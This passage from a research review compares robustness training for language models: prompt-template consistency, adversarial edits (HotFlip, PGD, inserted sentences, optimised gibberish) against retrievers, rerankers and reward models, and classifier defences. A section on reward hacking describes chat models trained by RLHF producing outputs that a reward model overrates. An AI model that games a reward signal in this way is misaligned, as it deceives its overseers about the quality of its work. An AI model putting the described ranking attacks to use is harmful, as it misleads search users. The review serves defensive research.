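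They also measured how much each method reduced the divergence between templates, which is PPCL's immediate aim. On new examples of the training tasks, the divergence in Llama 1B was 0.109 after single-template training, 0.032 after shuffled training and 0.024 with PPCL, so shuffled training alone achieved most of the reduction. On new tasks, PPCL's divergence was 0.088, slightly worse than the 0.084 after shuffled training. PPCL may have done better in Qiang and colleagues' tests because they trained and tested it on the same kinds of request.

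On those new tasks, the single-template model had the lowest divergence of all, 0.070, but also the lowest average score.

CoIN separated matching prompts from others far better than any other method when measured after the last word of the answer. The separation is needed at the end of the prompt, where the model starts to write, but there CoIN's advantage was at most 0.03 on the Qwen models, and on the Llama models it did worse than the best ordinary method. During training, CoIN compares representations that already include the correct answer, and the contrasting examples always have different answers. The model can therefore reduce the loss by representing the answer, without representing the question any better.

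Sadrieh tried to fix this by applying the contrast at the end of the prompt. This greatly improved the separation there in both small models. But the average score fell by 0.4 points on Llama 1B and by 4.4 on Qwen 0.6B, even though better separation had gone with somewhat higher scores across the other methods.

### Do conflicting updates cause the problem?

Sadrieh and Štefánik blame conflicts between templates for the performance of all-in-one training. While training the two Llama models this way, they regularly calculated each template's gradient separately. The gradients of at least two templates pointed in opposite directions for 57% of the parameters (the model's adjustable numbers) in Llama 1B and 64% of the trainable parameters in Llama 8B. The conflict was greatest in the early layers, which they attribute to the surface form of the prompt.

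Here is an invented example with two parameters and two templates.

| Update | Parameter 1 | Parameter 2 | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Template A | +4 | +3 | 5.00 |
| Template B | +4 | −2 | 4.47 |
| Average of A and B | +4 | +0.5 | 4.03 |

The templates agree on the first parameter and conflict on the second, so the conflict rate is 50%. Averaging keeps the whole change to the first parameter and cancels most of the change to the second. The averaged update is 15% shorter than the mean length of the two separate updates. In the Llama models, the corresponding reduction in length was 18–20%.

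A parameter counts as conflicting if even one template's gradient pushes it in the opposite direction from the others. If the directions for six templates were random, 97% of parameters would conflict. The datasets had just over six templates each on average, so the observed conflict rate of 57–64% means the templates agreed much more than chance would predict. The average cosine similarity between their gradients was about 0.54, so they also mostly pointed the same way by that measure.

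The study shows that conflict occurs during all-in-one training, but not that the conflict lowers scores. All-in-one training averaged only 0.3 points less than one-at-a-time training and had the smallest gap between templates. The 0.3-point difference could come from having fewer distinct examples in each batch rather than from conflict, since shuffled training also mixes templates within batches and its average matched that of one-at-a-time training.

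It is also unclear whether one-at-a-time training avoids the conflict. In the example, applying A's update and then B's changes the parameters by +8 and +1, the same as applying the averaged update twice. Real training can give different results, because the first update changes the gradient for the second, but much of the cancellation still happens over successive steps. The shorter average update may not matter much either, because the optimiser, AdamW, divides each parameter's step by the size of its recent gradients, which would offset a uniform reduction.

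Some cancellation may even be useful. If the change to the first parameter helps with the task and the change to the second helps only with a particular wording, the average keeps the change that matters for robustness.

Sadrieh's thesis comes closer to a causal test. Its method, Prompt-TIES, calculates a separate gradient for each template and drops the smallest 20% of its entries. For each parameter, it then picks the sign with the larger total and averages only the gradients with that sign. Without the dropping step, the method would give +4 and +3 in the example, because A outweighs B on the second parameter.

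Prompt-TIES scored slightly lower on average than ordinary all-in-one training, with 50.0 against 50.4 on Llama 1B and 54.1 against 54.7 on Qwen 0.6B. It should have scored higher if conflict were holding accuracy down. But the variance in scores for the same question across templates fell by 44% and 50%, so removing the conflict may have made the models more consistent across templates without making them more accurate.

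This reduction shrank to 11% and 2% when the models were scored on how they ranked the possible answers. Prompt-TIES also makes updates larger and discards some entries, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of conflict. On the two larger models, which Sadrieh trained with LoRA, most of the advantage disappeared.

The thesis also includes six COPA questions on which the shuffled Llama 1B model was most inconsistent. Prompt-TIES answered four of them the same way in all seven wordings. Three of those answers were right, but on the other question it chose "They took some time apart" as the likely effect of a couple getting engaged.

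### More templates help, with diminishing returns

The evidence that varied wordings help over the whole of training is much stronger than the evidence about how to mix them in a batch. Sadrieh trained the two small models on different numbers of templates. The table shows the average and worst-template scores for new tasks, and only the average for familiar tasks (new examples from the training datasets).

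| Templates per dataset | Llama 1B, new tasks | Qwen 0.6B, new tasks | Llama 1B, familiar tasks | Qwen 0.6B, familiar tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.1 / 27.4 | 52.1 / 37.9 | 58.1 | 62.2 |
| 2 | 52.7 / 32.6 | 53.2 / 37.9 | 66.1 | 65.9 |
| 3 | 49.1 / 26.9 | 53.8 / 39.2 | 67.8 | 67.7 |
| 5.3 on average | 52.2 / 30.9 | 54.8 / 44.1 | 70.5 | 69.8 |
| 6.3 on average | 54.1 / 37.5 | 54.9 / 45.2 | 69.9 | 70.2 |

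On familiar tasks, the second template added 8.0 points for Llama and 3.7 for Qwen. The third added less than 2 points for each, and going from 5.3 to 6.3 templates made almost no difference. On new tasks, Qwen improved at every step, but Llama lost 3.6 points with the third template. Sadrieh suggests that this template was a poor one for Llama, which had also scored lower when it trained on that template alone. Llama recovered with more templates, so the dip doesn't look like a general harmful effect of diversity.

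More templates also meant more training, because the model saw every example once in each template. Sadrieh and Štefánik tested the effect of the extra training by giving the single-template versions of the small models five passes through their data. The extra passes produced between an eighth and a third of shuffled training's gain in average score, and between a third and a half of its gain with the worst template. The rest of the gain is better evidence that varying the wording helps.

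Training on one well-chosen template per dataset worked less well than training on many. Sadrieh used the shuffled models' scores to pick the best and worst template for each dataset, then trained on each choice alone. Qwen did better after training on the "worst" templates (54.1) than on the "best" (53.2), and Llama did worse with either choice than with templates picked at random. For both models, every single-template run had a lower average than shuffled training on the two largest sets of templates (5.3 and 6.3 per dataset).

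### Unfamiliar wordings of a familiar task

In *Flip-Flop Consistency*, Hejabi, Rahmati and colleagues (2025) trained models on many wordings of each question without using correct answers. Suppose a yes-or-no question has ten wordings and the model answers "yes" to seven of them. The first part of the loss treats "yes" as correct and makes it more likely for all ten. The second part takes the most confident "yes" answers, for example the top three, and moves the model's probabilities for the other seven wordings towards the average of those three. If no answer has a majority, the method skips the question.

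They tested the method on the same 11 datasets that Sadrieh and Štefánik used for testing, but trained a separate model on each. For Qwen2.5-3B, agreement between templates rose by 11.6 points on average, and the F1 score, a measure of accuracy that counts both missed and false detections, rose by 8.9 points. Training on the majority answer alone raised agreement by 11.7 points and F1 by 8.4. As with PPCL, the consistency term added little beyond training on many wordings.

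The majority can also be wrong. On WiC, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, the method raised agreement from 85.0% to 87.0% but lowered F1 from 11.5 to 10.0.

For each of the three ANLI datasets, which test whether one sentence follows from another, Hejabi and colleagues also trained on 5 or 10 templates and tested on five held-out ones. Going from 5 to 10 training templates improved results on the first two datasets but slightly lowered them on the third. Results on the third improved again with 15 training templates, but each ANLI dataset has only 15 templates, so that run must have included the five test templates. The recovery therefore can't show that more diversity helps with unfamiliar wordings. The dip was small and occurred in only one dataset, so it doesn't establish that ten wordings are too many.

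### Three wordings or three times as many examples

Each new wording of an example adds a training prompt, so a developer with a limited training budget may have to choose between more wordings and more examples. Meng, Cao and Pottinger (2025), in *Robust LLM-based Column Type Annotation via Prompt Augmentation with LoRA Tuning*, compared the two on a task where a model labels table columns. A column containing London, Boston and Seattle, for instance, should get the label "Location".

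Performance on the task depends heavily on wording. Before fine-tuning, the small model FLAN-T5 Base had an F1 score of 0.193 on one dataset with a plain template and 0.004 with a rambling, chatty one. Meng and colleagues' training templates vary the phrasing and put the instruction, the column and the possible labels in three different orders.

They report that training on a third of the columns in all three templates gave results comparable to training on all the columns in one template. On their SOTAB dataset, the comparison is between about 43,500 columns in three wordings and 130,471 columns in one. Both sets contain about the same number of prompts, so the variety of wordings, rather than extra training, made up for having two-thirds fewer labelled columns.

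Meng and colleagues also filled the three templates with different samples of cells from each column, such as the shortest entries in one template and a random selection in another. The model therefore saw more of each column's contents as well as more ways of asking about it. They could have separated the two effects by using the same cells in all three templates.

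## Random edits against optimised attacks in retrieval and reward models

Spammers gain when a search engine ranks their advertisements first, so they have a reason to attack the models that score web pages. Developers can prepare a scoring model for such attacks by training it on random edits or on especially damaging edits found by an automated search.

In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) compared training on random edits with training on optimised attacks and found that the better method depended on the model. Neither gave much protection against whole sentences inserted into a text. Training on several kinds of change at once protected against more attacks than training on any single kind.

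### Three models that score text

A dense retriever turns a search query and every passage in a collection into lists of numbers, and scores each passage by how similar its list is to the query's. A reranker scores a passage by processing it together with the query. This is slower, so search systems usually apply it only to the retriever's best results. A reward model takes a prompt and a response and estimates how much people would like the response. Developers use its scores to train chat models.

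Tamber and colleagues built their retriever from BERT-base, their reranker from Qwen3-0.6B and their main reward model from Llama 3.2 3B, all small by current standards.

Scoring errors are clear failures because an irrelevant passage should never outrank a relevant one, whereas somebody has to judge whether a chat model's answer is harmful. Tamber and colleagues tested the search models by editing passages that people had labelled irrelevant, and counted an attack as successful when an edited passage ranked first. They tested the reward model on 100 prompts, each with one preferred and three rejected responses, and counted an attack as successful when an edited rejected response outscored the preferred one. They used only prompts that every model ranked correctly before the attack.

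The edits can also be much heavier than in a film review, because an irrelevant passage is still irrelevant if it turns into gibberish. But some edits change the subject. For the query "is caffeine an narcotic", a passage about trees ranked first after 113 word swaps, by which point it described rats craving coffee and was no longer entirely off the subject.

### How the attacks choose their edits

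The simplest attack makes random edits, such as changing letters and repeating or moving words. At each step, it keeps the 16 highest-scoring versions and makes 16 variants of each. It runs for up to 512 steps, so it may score about 131,000 versions of one passage. A masked-word attack works similarly, but uses another language model to generate replacement words that fit the context.

HotFlip uses the scoring model's gradients, so the attacker needs access to the model's internals. Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017) developed it in *HotFlip* for classifiers that read text one character at a time. In one of their examples, changing "mood" to "mooP" made the classifier switch its label for a news item about Soweto from "World" to "Sci/Tech", with 95% confidence.

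A text of 300 characters with an alphabet of 70 has 20,700 possible one-character changes. HotFlip estimates the effect of all of them from one run of the model and one gradient calculation. If $J$ is the quantity the attacker wants to raise, the estimated effect of replacing token $a$ with token $b$ at position $i$ is

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial x_i^{(b)}} - \frac{\partial J}{\partial x_i^{(a)}},$$

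where $x_i^{(b)}$ is 1 if $b$ stands at that position and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose the derivative is 0.2 for the current word, "leaves", and 1.5 for "coffee". The swap should then raise $J$ by about 1.3. The estimate is rough, and it changes as the text changes, so a careful attacker recalculates it after every swap.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) changes the numbers that represent words inside the model instead of the words themselves. It moves them in the direction that raises the loss fastest, and pulls them back if they go further than a set distance, $\epsilon$. The result usually doesn't correspond to a real word, so Tamber and colleagues used PGD only in adversarial training, to approximate the inner maximum.

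Ebrahimi and colleagues had already compared random and optimised edits as training data for a news classifier. They then attacked every version with HotFlip.

| Changes added in training | Errors on clean text | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.27% | 98.16% |
| Random characters | 8.60% | 95.63% |
| Worst-case shifts in the character embeddings | 8.03% | 87.43% |
| HotFlip changes | 7.65% | 69.32% |

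Training on random changes barely helped, and training on HotFlip attacks helped much more. But the test also used HotFlip, so the result doesn't show how either kind of training would do against a different attack.

The gap between random and optimised inputs can be even wider at test time. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) attacked a reward model that had ranked first on the public benchmark RewardBench 2. Random strings of tokens never scored higher than answers written by GPT-5. But when they used reinforcement learning to optimise the gibberish, with only the reward model's scores as feedback, between 97.6% and 100% of the resulting texts scored higher than GPT-5's answers.

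### Random edits or HotFlip?

For random edits, Tamber and colleagues added a penalty to the loss when an edited text scored higher than its original. This is closer to consistency training than to plain augmentation, although it penalises only increases in score. The experiment compares kinds of edit, and it can't show how well plain augmentation would have worked because they did not use it.

They trained each model at three strengths, set by the weight of the extra loss term or, for PGD, by $\epsilon$. The table gives the success rate of the HotFlip attack after medium-strength training, with the average number of steps to success in brackets.

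| Training | Retriever | Reranker | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 100% (16.2) | 97.9% (61.8) | 95.3% (93.8) |
| Random edits | 100% (20.3) | 95.2% (106) | 88.0% (176) |
| HotFlip | 100% (18.4) | 88.3% (178) | 68.3% (258) |
| PGD | 100% (17.4) | 97.6% (76.2) | 92.7% (123) |
| Inserted text | 100% (16.0) | 100% (52.4) | 92.0% (142) |
| Paraphrases | 100% (16.1) | 98.3% (55.4) | 94.0% (118) |
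| Combined | 100% (24.2) | 94.5% (151) | 64.7% (272) |

At medium strength, the retriever trained on random edits withstood HotFlip attacks slightly longer than the one trained on HotFlip (20.3 steps against 18.4). The comparison could be unfair because "medium" doesn't mean the same thing for both methods, but random edits did better at high strength too (24.3 steps against 21.8). The HotFlip-trained retriever was also worse at ordinary search.

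On the reward model, HotFlip training was clearly better than training on random edits. It cut the HotFlip attack's success rate from 95.3% to 68.3%, while random-edit training cut it to 88.0%. With high-strength training, the rates were 42.0% and 70.0%, respectively. High-strength HotFlip training also protected against the random-edit attack about as well as random-edit training did, with success rates of 30.3% and 29.7%.

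The reranker's results are harder to interpret. At medium strength, HotFlip training did much better than random edits against HotFlip. At high strength, the two methods were close against HotFlip (188 steps for HotFlip training and 168 for random edits), but random edits did far better against the random-edit attack, which succeeded 30.2% of the time, compared with 85.2% after HotFlip training. However, Tamber and colleagues varied the weight on random edits by a factor of 1,024 and the weight on HotFlip by a factor of only 4, so heavier HotFlip training might have done better.

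PGD was usually weaker than either method against text edits. One plausible reason is that small shifts in the embeddings don't resemble a real word swap, which replaces one word's embedding with that of a quite different word.

Most attacks still succeeded when they had enough steps, so the number of steps is often more informative than the success rate. Training on random edits can also look like a near-complete defence or a modest one, depending on the size of the search. Against the retriever, a smaller search of up to 128 steps succeeded 72.2% of the time before training and 9.3% after high-strength training. With the full search, the figures were 99.7% and 78.0%.

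A bigger model isn't reliably safer. Tamber and colleagues also used HotFlip to attack three published Skywork reward models. The attack succeeded against 86.3% of responses for the 1-billion-parameter model, 68.3% for the 3-billion-parameter model and 88.0% for the 8-billion-parameter model.

The results for the BERT retriever may not carry over to newer search systems. In *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers*, Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues (2026) found that retrievers built from large language models handle typos better than BERT-style ones, and also do better when an attacker who can see the model's internals plants optimised passages in the collection. Both kinds still had trouble with synonyms.

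### Inserted text

Some attacks add new words without changing the existing ones. *Illusions of Relevance* (Tamber and Lin, 2025) showed that retrievers, rerankers and language models acting as judges are all vulnerable to this. An attacker can insert an advertisement into a relevant passage, or the search query into an irrelevant one. In an example from the 2026 study, inserting the caffeine query into the middle of a spy novel's blurb moved the blurb to first place for that query.

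For the sentence test, Tamber and colleagues added an unrelated sentence to highly relevant passages and preferred responses. The attack succeeded if this raised the text's score. These are the success rates after medium-strength training.

| Training | Retriever | Reranker | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 31.2% | 21.1% | 2.33% |
| Random edits | 29.5% | 23.0% | 1.79% |
| HotFlip | 30.2% | 21.8% | 2.04% |
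| PGD | 28.2% | 20.1% | 1.99% |
| Inserted text | 10.2% | 0.20% | 0.03% |

Training on inserted text was the only method that made much difference. Random edits raised the reranker's failure rate at every strength, to between 23.0% and 28.9%. PGD lowered the reward model's failure rate at medium strength but raised it to about 4% at the other two strengths.

The poor transfer isn't surprising. Random edits and HotFlip swaps produce odd spellings and strange word sequences, which a model can learn to score low. An inserted advertisement is fluent, so what the model learned doesn't apply to it.

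Transfer in the other direction, from training on inserted text to resisting edits, depended on the model. The reranker became slightly easier to fool, and HotFlip needed 52.4 steps instead of 61.8. The reward model became harder to fool, and the number of steps rose from 93.8 to 142, a larger gain than PGD gave. Tamber and colleagues don't establish why the reward model differs.

Filtering out inserted text beforehand is also difficult. Tamber and Lin trained classifiers to detect it, but the classifiers performed inconsistently on unfamiliar topics and writing styles.

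### Paraphrase training

Training on paraphrases gave the weakest results of the five single methods. For the reward model, medium-strength training cut HotFlip's success rate by about 1 point, while high-strength training raised it slightly. Stronger training also made the reranker easier to fool with random edits and HotFlip swaps. Tamber and colleagues therefore left paraphrases out of their combined method.

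None of their attacks was a paraphrase, though, so the results show that the training transferred poorly to other attacks, but not whether it helped against paraphrases.

In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) got much better results from paraphrase training. Their benchmark applies 28 kinds of change to pairs of responses, including typos, extra quotation marks and comments added to code. Some changes are meant to mislead, but Wu and colleagues did not optimise them against any particular model.

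They also compared plain augmentation with a consistency penalty on the squared difference between the scores for a response and its paraphrase. Each cell below gives the percentage of pairs that the reward model ranked correctly, first on clean inputs and then on altered ones.

| Test subset | Standard training | Augmentation | Consistency penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6 / 78.3 | 93.0 / 80.8 | 90.5 / 82.6 |
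| Chat Hard | 70.6 / 54.1 | 67.5 / 54.6 | 66.4 / 57.7 |
| Safety | 84.6 / 75.3 | 79.8 / 72.6 | 78.9 / 73.1 |
| Reasoning | 86.6 / 65.9 | 85.2 / 67.0 | 84.9 / 69.1 |

In all four subsets, the penalty scored higher than augmentation on altered inputs but lower on clean ones. Wu and colleagues emphasise that it roughly halved the drop from clean to altered inputs on Chat Hard, from 16.6 points to 8.7. As with the code models, more than half of that reduction came from a lower clean score, which fell by 4.2 points while the altered score rose by 3.6. On Safety, both methods lowered both the clean and altered scores.

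Still, the penalty improved results on altered inputs in the other three subsets, and the gains extended well beyond paraphrases. On Chat Hard, the drop under paraphrase hardly changed (6.6 points with standard training, 6.4 with the penalty), but the drop under the other changes fell from 17.1 points to 8.9. So paraphrase training can transfer to other kinds of change. The most likely reason it looked so weak in the study by Tamber and colleagues is that their attackers searched for edits that worked, although the models and loss functions also differed.

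### Four kinds of training at once

The combined method uses random edits, HotFlip, PGD and inserted text together, each at medium strength. It is a useful test, at least for training a model's weights, of Shi and colleagues' claim that too much variety in the perturbations does harm.

Combined training showed little sign of harm. Against the reward model, the random-edit attack succeeded 62.7% of the time after combined training and 67.0% after training on random edits alone. HotFlip succeeded 64.7% of the time after combined training and 68.3% after HotFlip training alone. The retriever with combined training was also the most resistant to all three kinds of editing attack when every method was at medium strength.

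Training on a single attack sometimes protected against that attack better than combined training did. The reranker trained on HotFlip alone lasted 178 steps against it, compared with 151 for the combined one. Training on inserted text alone was only marginally better against inserted sentences, both in the retriever (10.2% compared with 10.4%) and in the reranker (0.20% compared with 0.32%).

But the combined method also involves more adversarial training in total, because it combines four medium-strength methods. A fairer test of variety would compare it with one method at higher strength. The table makes this comparison using the published results, with average steps in brackets.

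| Model and training | Random-edit attack | HotFlip attack | Masked-word attack | Inserted sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retriever, combined | 93.5% (163) | 100% (24.2) | 100% (44.0) | 10.4% |
| Retriever, strong random edits | 78.0% (263) | 100% (24.3) | 99.7% (46.2) | 27.3% |
| Reranker, combined | 80.8% (273) | 94.5% (151) | 92.4% (116) | 0.32% |
| Reranker, strong random edits | 30.2% (450) | 92.1% (168) | 88.7% (138) | 23.4% |
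| Reward model, combined | 62.7% (276) | 64.7% (272) | 97.0% (83.1) | 0.03% |
| Reward model, strong HotFlip | 30.3% (403) | 42.0% (382) | 89.7% (140) | 1.04% |

In each pair, the single method did at least as well against all three editing attacks, and often much better, but the combined method was far better against inserted sentences. Variety therefore seems to help mainly by covering an attack that the single method misses. These comparisons give no evidence that a mixture protects better against edits than one well-chosen method with a heavier weight.

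This comparison is itself biased because it picks the best single method for each model after seeing the results. A high-strength combination might also have beaten both.

### Performance on clean inputs

Combined training improved robustness without making search results worse on average. Tamber and colleagues measured search quality with NDCG@10, which is higher when relevant passages are near the top of the first ten results. Combined training raised the average score over 12 datasets from 57.0 to 57.7 for the retriever and from 61.5 to 62.4 for the reranker. The reward model's average accuracy fell slightly, from 63.3% to 62.9%, but the accuracy of a larger version with 8 billion parameters rose from 66.9% to 67.8%.

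Changes this small could partly be due to chance. An average can also hide a large loss on one dataset. High-strength PGD raised the retriever's average by 0.3 points but lowered its score on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, from 51.6 to 42.5.

### Reward hacking

Reward models also face optimisation pressure when nobody is attacking them. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a chat model to write responses that the reward model scores highly, including those it overrates. This leads to reward hacking, in which scores rise but the responses don't get better.

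Tamber and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model in this way, using either an ordinary reward model or one with combined training. With the combined-training reward model, the Llama model's output probabilities moved less from their starting point, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Its answers also did slightly better in comparisons judged by another language model, Gemini 3 Flash. With a light penalty on drifting from the starting point, they were rated better 46.3% of the time, against 42.6% for answers from the model trained with the ordinary reward model. With a heavier penalty, the figures were 46.1% and 39.9%.

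Both differences are statistically significant but small, and a language model judge has its own weaknesses. The experiment also trained only on random edits, optimised edits and inserted text together, so it can't show which of them helped.

Wu and colleagues found a similar benefit from their consistency penalty. They used reward models to choose the best of 64 responses or to choose responses for further training. Another language model compared the results and preferred those from the reward model trained with the penalty in up to 59% of comparisons.

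Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) compared random and optimised examples more directly in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*. They used reinforcement learning to train a language model to write responses that the target reward model scored highly and a second reward model scored very low. They found different flaws in different reward models. One gave high scores to responses that just repeated the prompt, and another to text without punctuation.

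Bukharin and colleagues then added about 1,000 of these responses to the training data as bad examples and retrained the reward model. RLHF with the new reward model kept improving the chat model for two to three times as many steps as usual. RRM, a rival method that adds randomly chosen responses from other prompts, also worked well, but training was less stable. This favours optimised examples, though the two sets differ in content as well as in how they were chosen. The search also tripled the compute for the whole process, from 224 to 672 GPU-hours.

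Adding many more than 1,000 optimised responses made the final chat model worse. Bukharin and colleagues suggest that the responses were too similar to one another, so the reward model overfitted to them. Shi and colleagues gave the opposite explanation for their poor prompts, and neither explanation has been tested.

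## Adding more adversarial copies and more perturbation types to text classifiers

Testing how many perturbed examples to add is simpler with text classifiers than with reward models, because every example has one correct label and training takes little enough compute to repeat with different amounts of data.

### One to four adversarial copies of each sentence

In *Adversarial Defence without Adversarial Defence*, Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned BERT on SST-2, which has 6,920 training sentences from film reviews. They added one to four adversarial copies of every sentence and kept the original labels.

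The tests used three attack programs. TextFooler and PWWS replace important words with synonyms, and TextBugger changes both characters and words. The "performance drop rate", another name for relative degradation, was calculated for each program and then averaged across the three. BERT with ordinary fine-tuning classified 92.09% of clean sentences correctly, but only 6.32% under TextFooler, 30.37% under TextBugger and 13.78% under PWWS. Its drop rates were therefore 93.14%, 67.02% and 85.03%, which average 81.73%.

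The average drop generally shrank as the number of copies rose, until the training set reached four to five times its original size. Beyond that, extra copies stopped helping but did no clear harm. None of the enlarged sets matched PURE, a defence by the same team that uses no adversarial copies and had an average drop of 58.35%.

A fourth copy may still contain something new despite the plateau. Each additional copy raises the perturbed share of the training data by less than the one before. The copies were also made before training, so one that fools an ordinary BERT may be easy for a model that has trained on thousands like it. The attack programs, however, run a new search for weaknesses in the finished model.

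In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) attacked the current model in every round of training to make 200 new adversarial examples. They added these to a pool, then trained the model on 1,000 examples drawn from the pool and from clean data. After five rounds, with at most 1,000 attacked examples in the pool, the attack success rate on several tasks had fallen from above 90% to below 20%. Further rounds brought it below 5%, and accuracy on clean inputs usually stayed the same or improved.

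This suggests that a few fresh copies can help more than many old ones, but the two experiments aren't directly comparable. Howe and colleagues mostly used the GCG attack, which adds ten tokens to the end of a text and improves them step by step using the model's gradients. They trained and tested on the same attack, and a model can learn to ignore odd text at the end of an email more easily than it can learn to handle rewritten sentences.

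### How PURE works without copies

PURE changes how BERT turns a sentence into a single list of numbers. BERT's last layer produces one such list, or vector, for each token. PURE stacks the vectors into a matrix $X$, finds the direction $v_1$ that accounts for most of their size, and removes it:

$$X \leftarrow X - (Xv_1)v_1^\top.$$

Suppose a sentence has two tokens with the vectors (5, 1) and (5, −1). The dominant direction is the first coordinate, and removing it leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), so only the difference between the tokens remains. Wang and colleagues argue that the dominant direction mostly reflects frequent words and that attackers exploit it. PURE then applies a simple form of self-attention, which updates each token's vector using the others, and averages the results.

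The removal step accounts for less of the benefit than this explanation suggests. These figures for SST-2 average the three attacks.

| Version of BERT | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Relative degradation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 92.1% | 16.8% | 81.7% |
| Removal only | 91.7% | 20.7% | 77.4% |
| Self-attention only | 92.0% | 26.0% | 71.7% |
| Both (PURE) | 90.9% | 37.9% | 58.4% |

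Some of the protection also comes from randomness. PURE estimates the dominant direction with a fast randomised method, so its output varies slightly between runs. With an exact calculation, the drop on SST-2 rose to about 64%. On MRPC, where the model judges whether two sentences are paraphrases, it rose from 79% to 93%, close to the 96% of an undefended model. Wang and colleagues speculate that unpredictable outputs make it harder for an attacker to search for changes that fool the model. If so, an attacker who submits each text several times and averages the answers might succeed more often.

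PURE's score is also sensitive to a scaling factor in the self-attention step. Accuracy under TextFooler was 30.4% at the chosen value of 1.5, but 23.3% at 1.0 and 20.5% at 2.0. Wang and colleagues apparently compared these values on the test set, which would make the 58.35% figure somewhat too high.

The method worked well on most models of BERT's type but hardly at all on Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small generative model, where it only reduced the drop from 79.6% to 78.0%. Abouzaid, Wang and colleagues (2026) report much better results for Llama 3 8B in *Hybrid Adversarial Defence for Natural Language Understanding Tasks*. With component removal, accuracy under attack was between 70.5% and 76.3% on four datasets, compared with 22.1% to 67.3% with FreeLB, a form of adversarial training that perturbs word embeddings. However, their undefended model scored 44.0% on clean HotpotQA questions and 51.0%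 on attacked ones. An attack shouldn't raise accuracy, so something other than robustness probably affected the scores.

### One kind of change, a sequence or a mixture

Adding more copies of the same kind may bring diminishing returns, but a developer can also add new kinds. Gupta, Pandya and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Concurrent Robustness of Language Models Across Diverse Challenge Sets*, tested this on a task where a model reads a table and decides whether a statement about it is true, false or impossible to judge. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, an older model similar to BERT, on ordinary examples, then trained it further on five kinds of altered statements.

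Only the typos and paraphrases are perturbations in the strict sense. The other three types change a fact, and therefore the correct answer, for example by turning "has run over 5 years" into "has run over 10 years". Gupta and colleagues updated the labels to match.

The table gives accuracy in per cent. Each single-kind model and each sequence used 500 examples per kind, and each altered test set has 1,000 examples.

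| Further training | Original test | Typos | Negation | Numbers | Locations | Paraphrases | Average of altered sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.7 | 57.3 | 46.9 | 67.2 | 70.2 | 67.1 | 61.7 |
| Typos | 75.3 | 59.2 | 43.7 | 64.3 | 66.0 | 68.3 | 60.3 |
| Negation | 66.9 | 52.8 | 71.9 | 69.6 | 69.7 | 62.4 | 65.3 |
| Numbers | 62.1 | 47.3 | 49.6 | 85.4 | 83.0 | 57.6 | 64.6 |
| Locations | 55.8 | 47.4 | 53.9 | 84.6 | 86.1 | 53.5 | 65.1 |
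| Paraphrases | 73.6 | 58.3 | 40.8 | 70.3 | 67.8 | 66.8 | 60.8 |
| Sequence ending in numbers | 61.7 | 48.8 | 54.6 | 85.4 | 85.4 | 56.6 | 66.2 |
| Sequence starting with numbers | 74.7 | 58.9 | 57.3 | 56.1 | 65.3 | 68.0 | 61.1 |
| Mixture, 100 of each | 70.4 | 56.0 | 58.5 | 78.8 | 78.5 | 66.0 | 67.6 |
| Mixture, 500 of each | 72.6 | 57.0 | 66.1 | 82.0 | 80.5 | 65.6 | 70.2 |

Training on changed numbers raised accuracy on changed locations by 12.8 points, and training on changed locations raised accuracy on changed numbers by even more. But both cut accuracy on typos by about 10 points and sharply reduced accuracy on the original test. This may be because changing a number or place usually makes a true statement false. A model could then score well on those two sets by answering "false" more often, which would lower its accuracy on the other sets.

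In sequential training, the order strongly affected the results because the model forgot its earlier training. A model trained only on numbers scored 85.4% on them. When numbers came first and locations, negation, paraphrases and typos followed, the final score on numbers was 56.1%, 11 points lower than before any of this training. The reverse order kept the gains on numbers and locations but lost 11 points on the original test. Two other orders did no better overall, with averages of 63.9% and 59.8%.

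Mixing the five kinds avoided most of this. The smaller mixture had 500 examples, the same as each single-kind set, and training on it gave an average score on the altered tests 2.3 points above that of the best single-kind set. Because these sets were the same size and had the same perturbed share (100%), this is good evidence that variety helped. A mixture also gave the best all-round results in the code-model experiments.

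Each single-kind model still did better than the mixture on its own kind of change. The smaller mixture had only 100 examples of each kind, which could explain its gap, but the larger one had 500 and still trailed by 5.8 points on negation, 5.6 on locations and 3.4 on numbers. So mixing seems to lower performance on these three kinds, though much less than forgetting does. The gaps for typos and paraphrases were only 2.2 and 1.2 points, small enough to be due to chance.

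Paraphrases were the only kind of perturbation that further training didn't help with. The model scored 67.1% on them before further training, 66.8% after training on paraphrases, and 65.6% after training on the larger mixture. Training on typos gave the highest score, 68.3%, but a gain of about a point on 1,000 questions means little. RoBERTa may already have understood the paraphrases about as well as the originals, in which case its remaining errors were in reasoning, which training on new wordings couldn't fix.

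Including typos and paraphrases in the mixture also helped preserve accuracy on the original test. When Gupta and colleagues left them out and trained on 500 examples each of negation, numbers and locations, accuracy fell to 58.0%, compared with 72.6% when they were included. Typos and paraphrases keep the statement's original label, so they probably served the same purpose as clean examples in ordinary augmentation. Adding clean examples instead might have given the same protection.

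Gupta and colleagues also prompted GPT-3.5 with a description of one kind of change and worked examples. A prompt about typos raised accuracy on all five kinds of change, from an average of 57.6% to 67.1%. But a prompt with worked examples of unaltered statements reached 64.2%, so only about 3 points of the gain came from the material on typos.

### Random or worst-case word substitutions

A developer who has chosen the kinds of change still has to choose particular copies. For word substitutions, random copies cover only a tiny part of what an attacker can try. In the early study *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (2019), Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues tried to close this gap with a formal guarantee covering every combination of substitutions from a fixed set. Such a guarantee is stronger than a good score against one attack program, but it does not cover typos or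 words outside the set.

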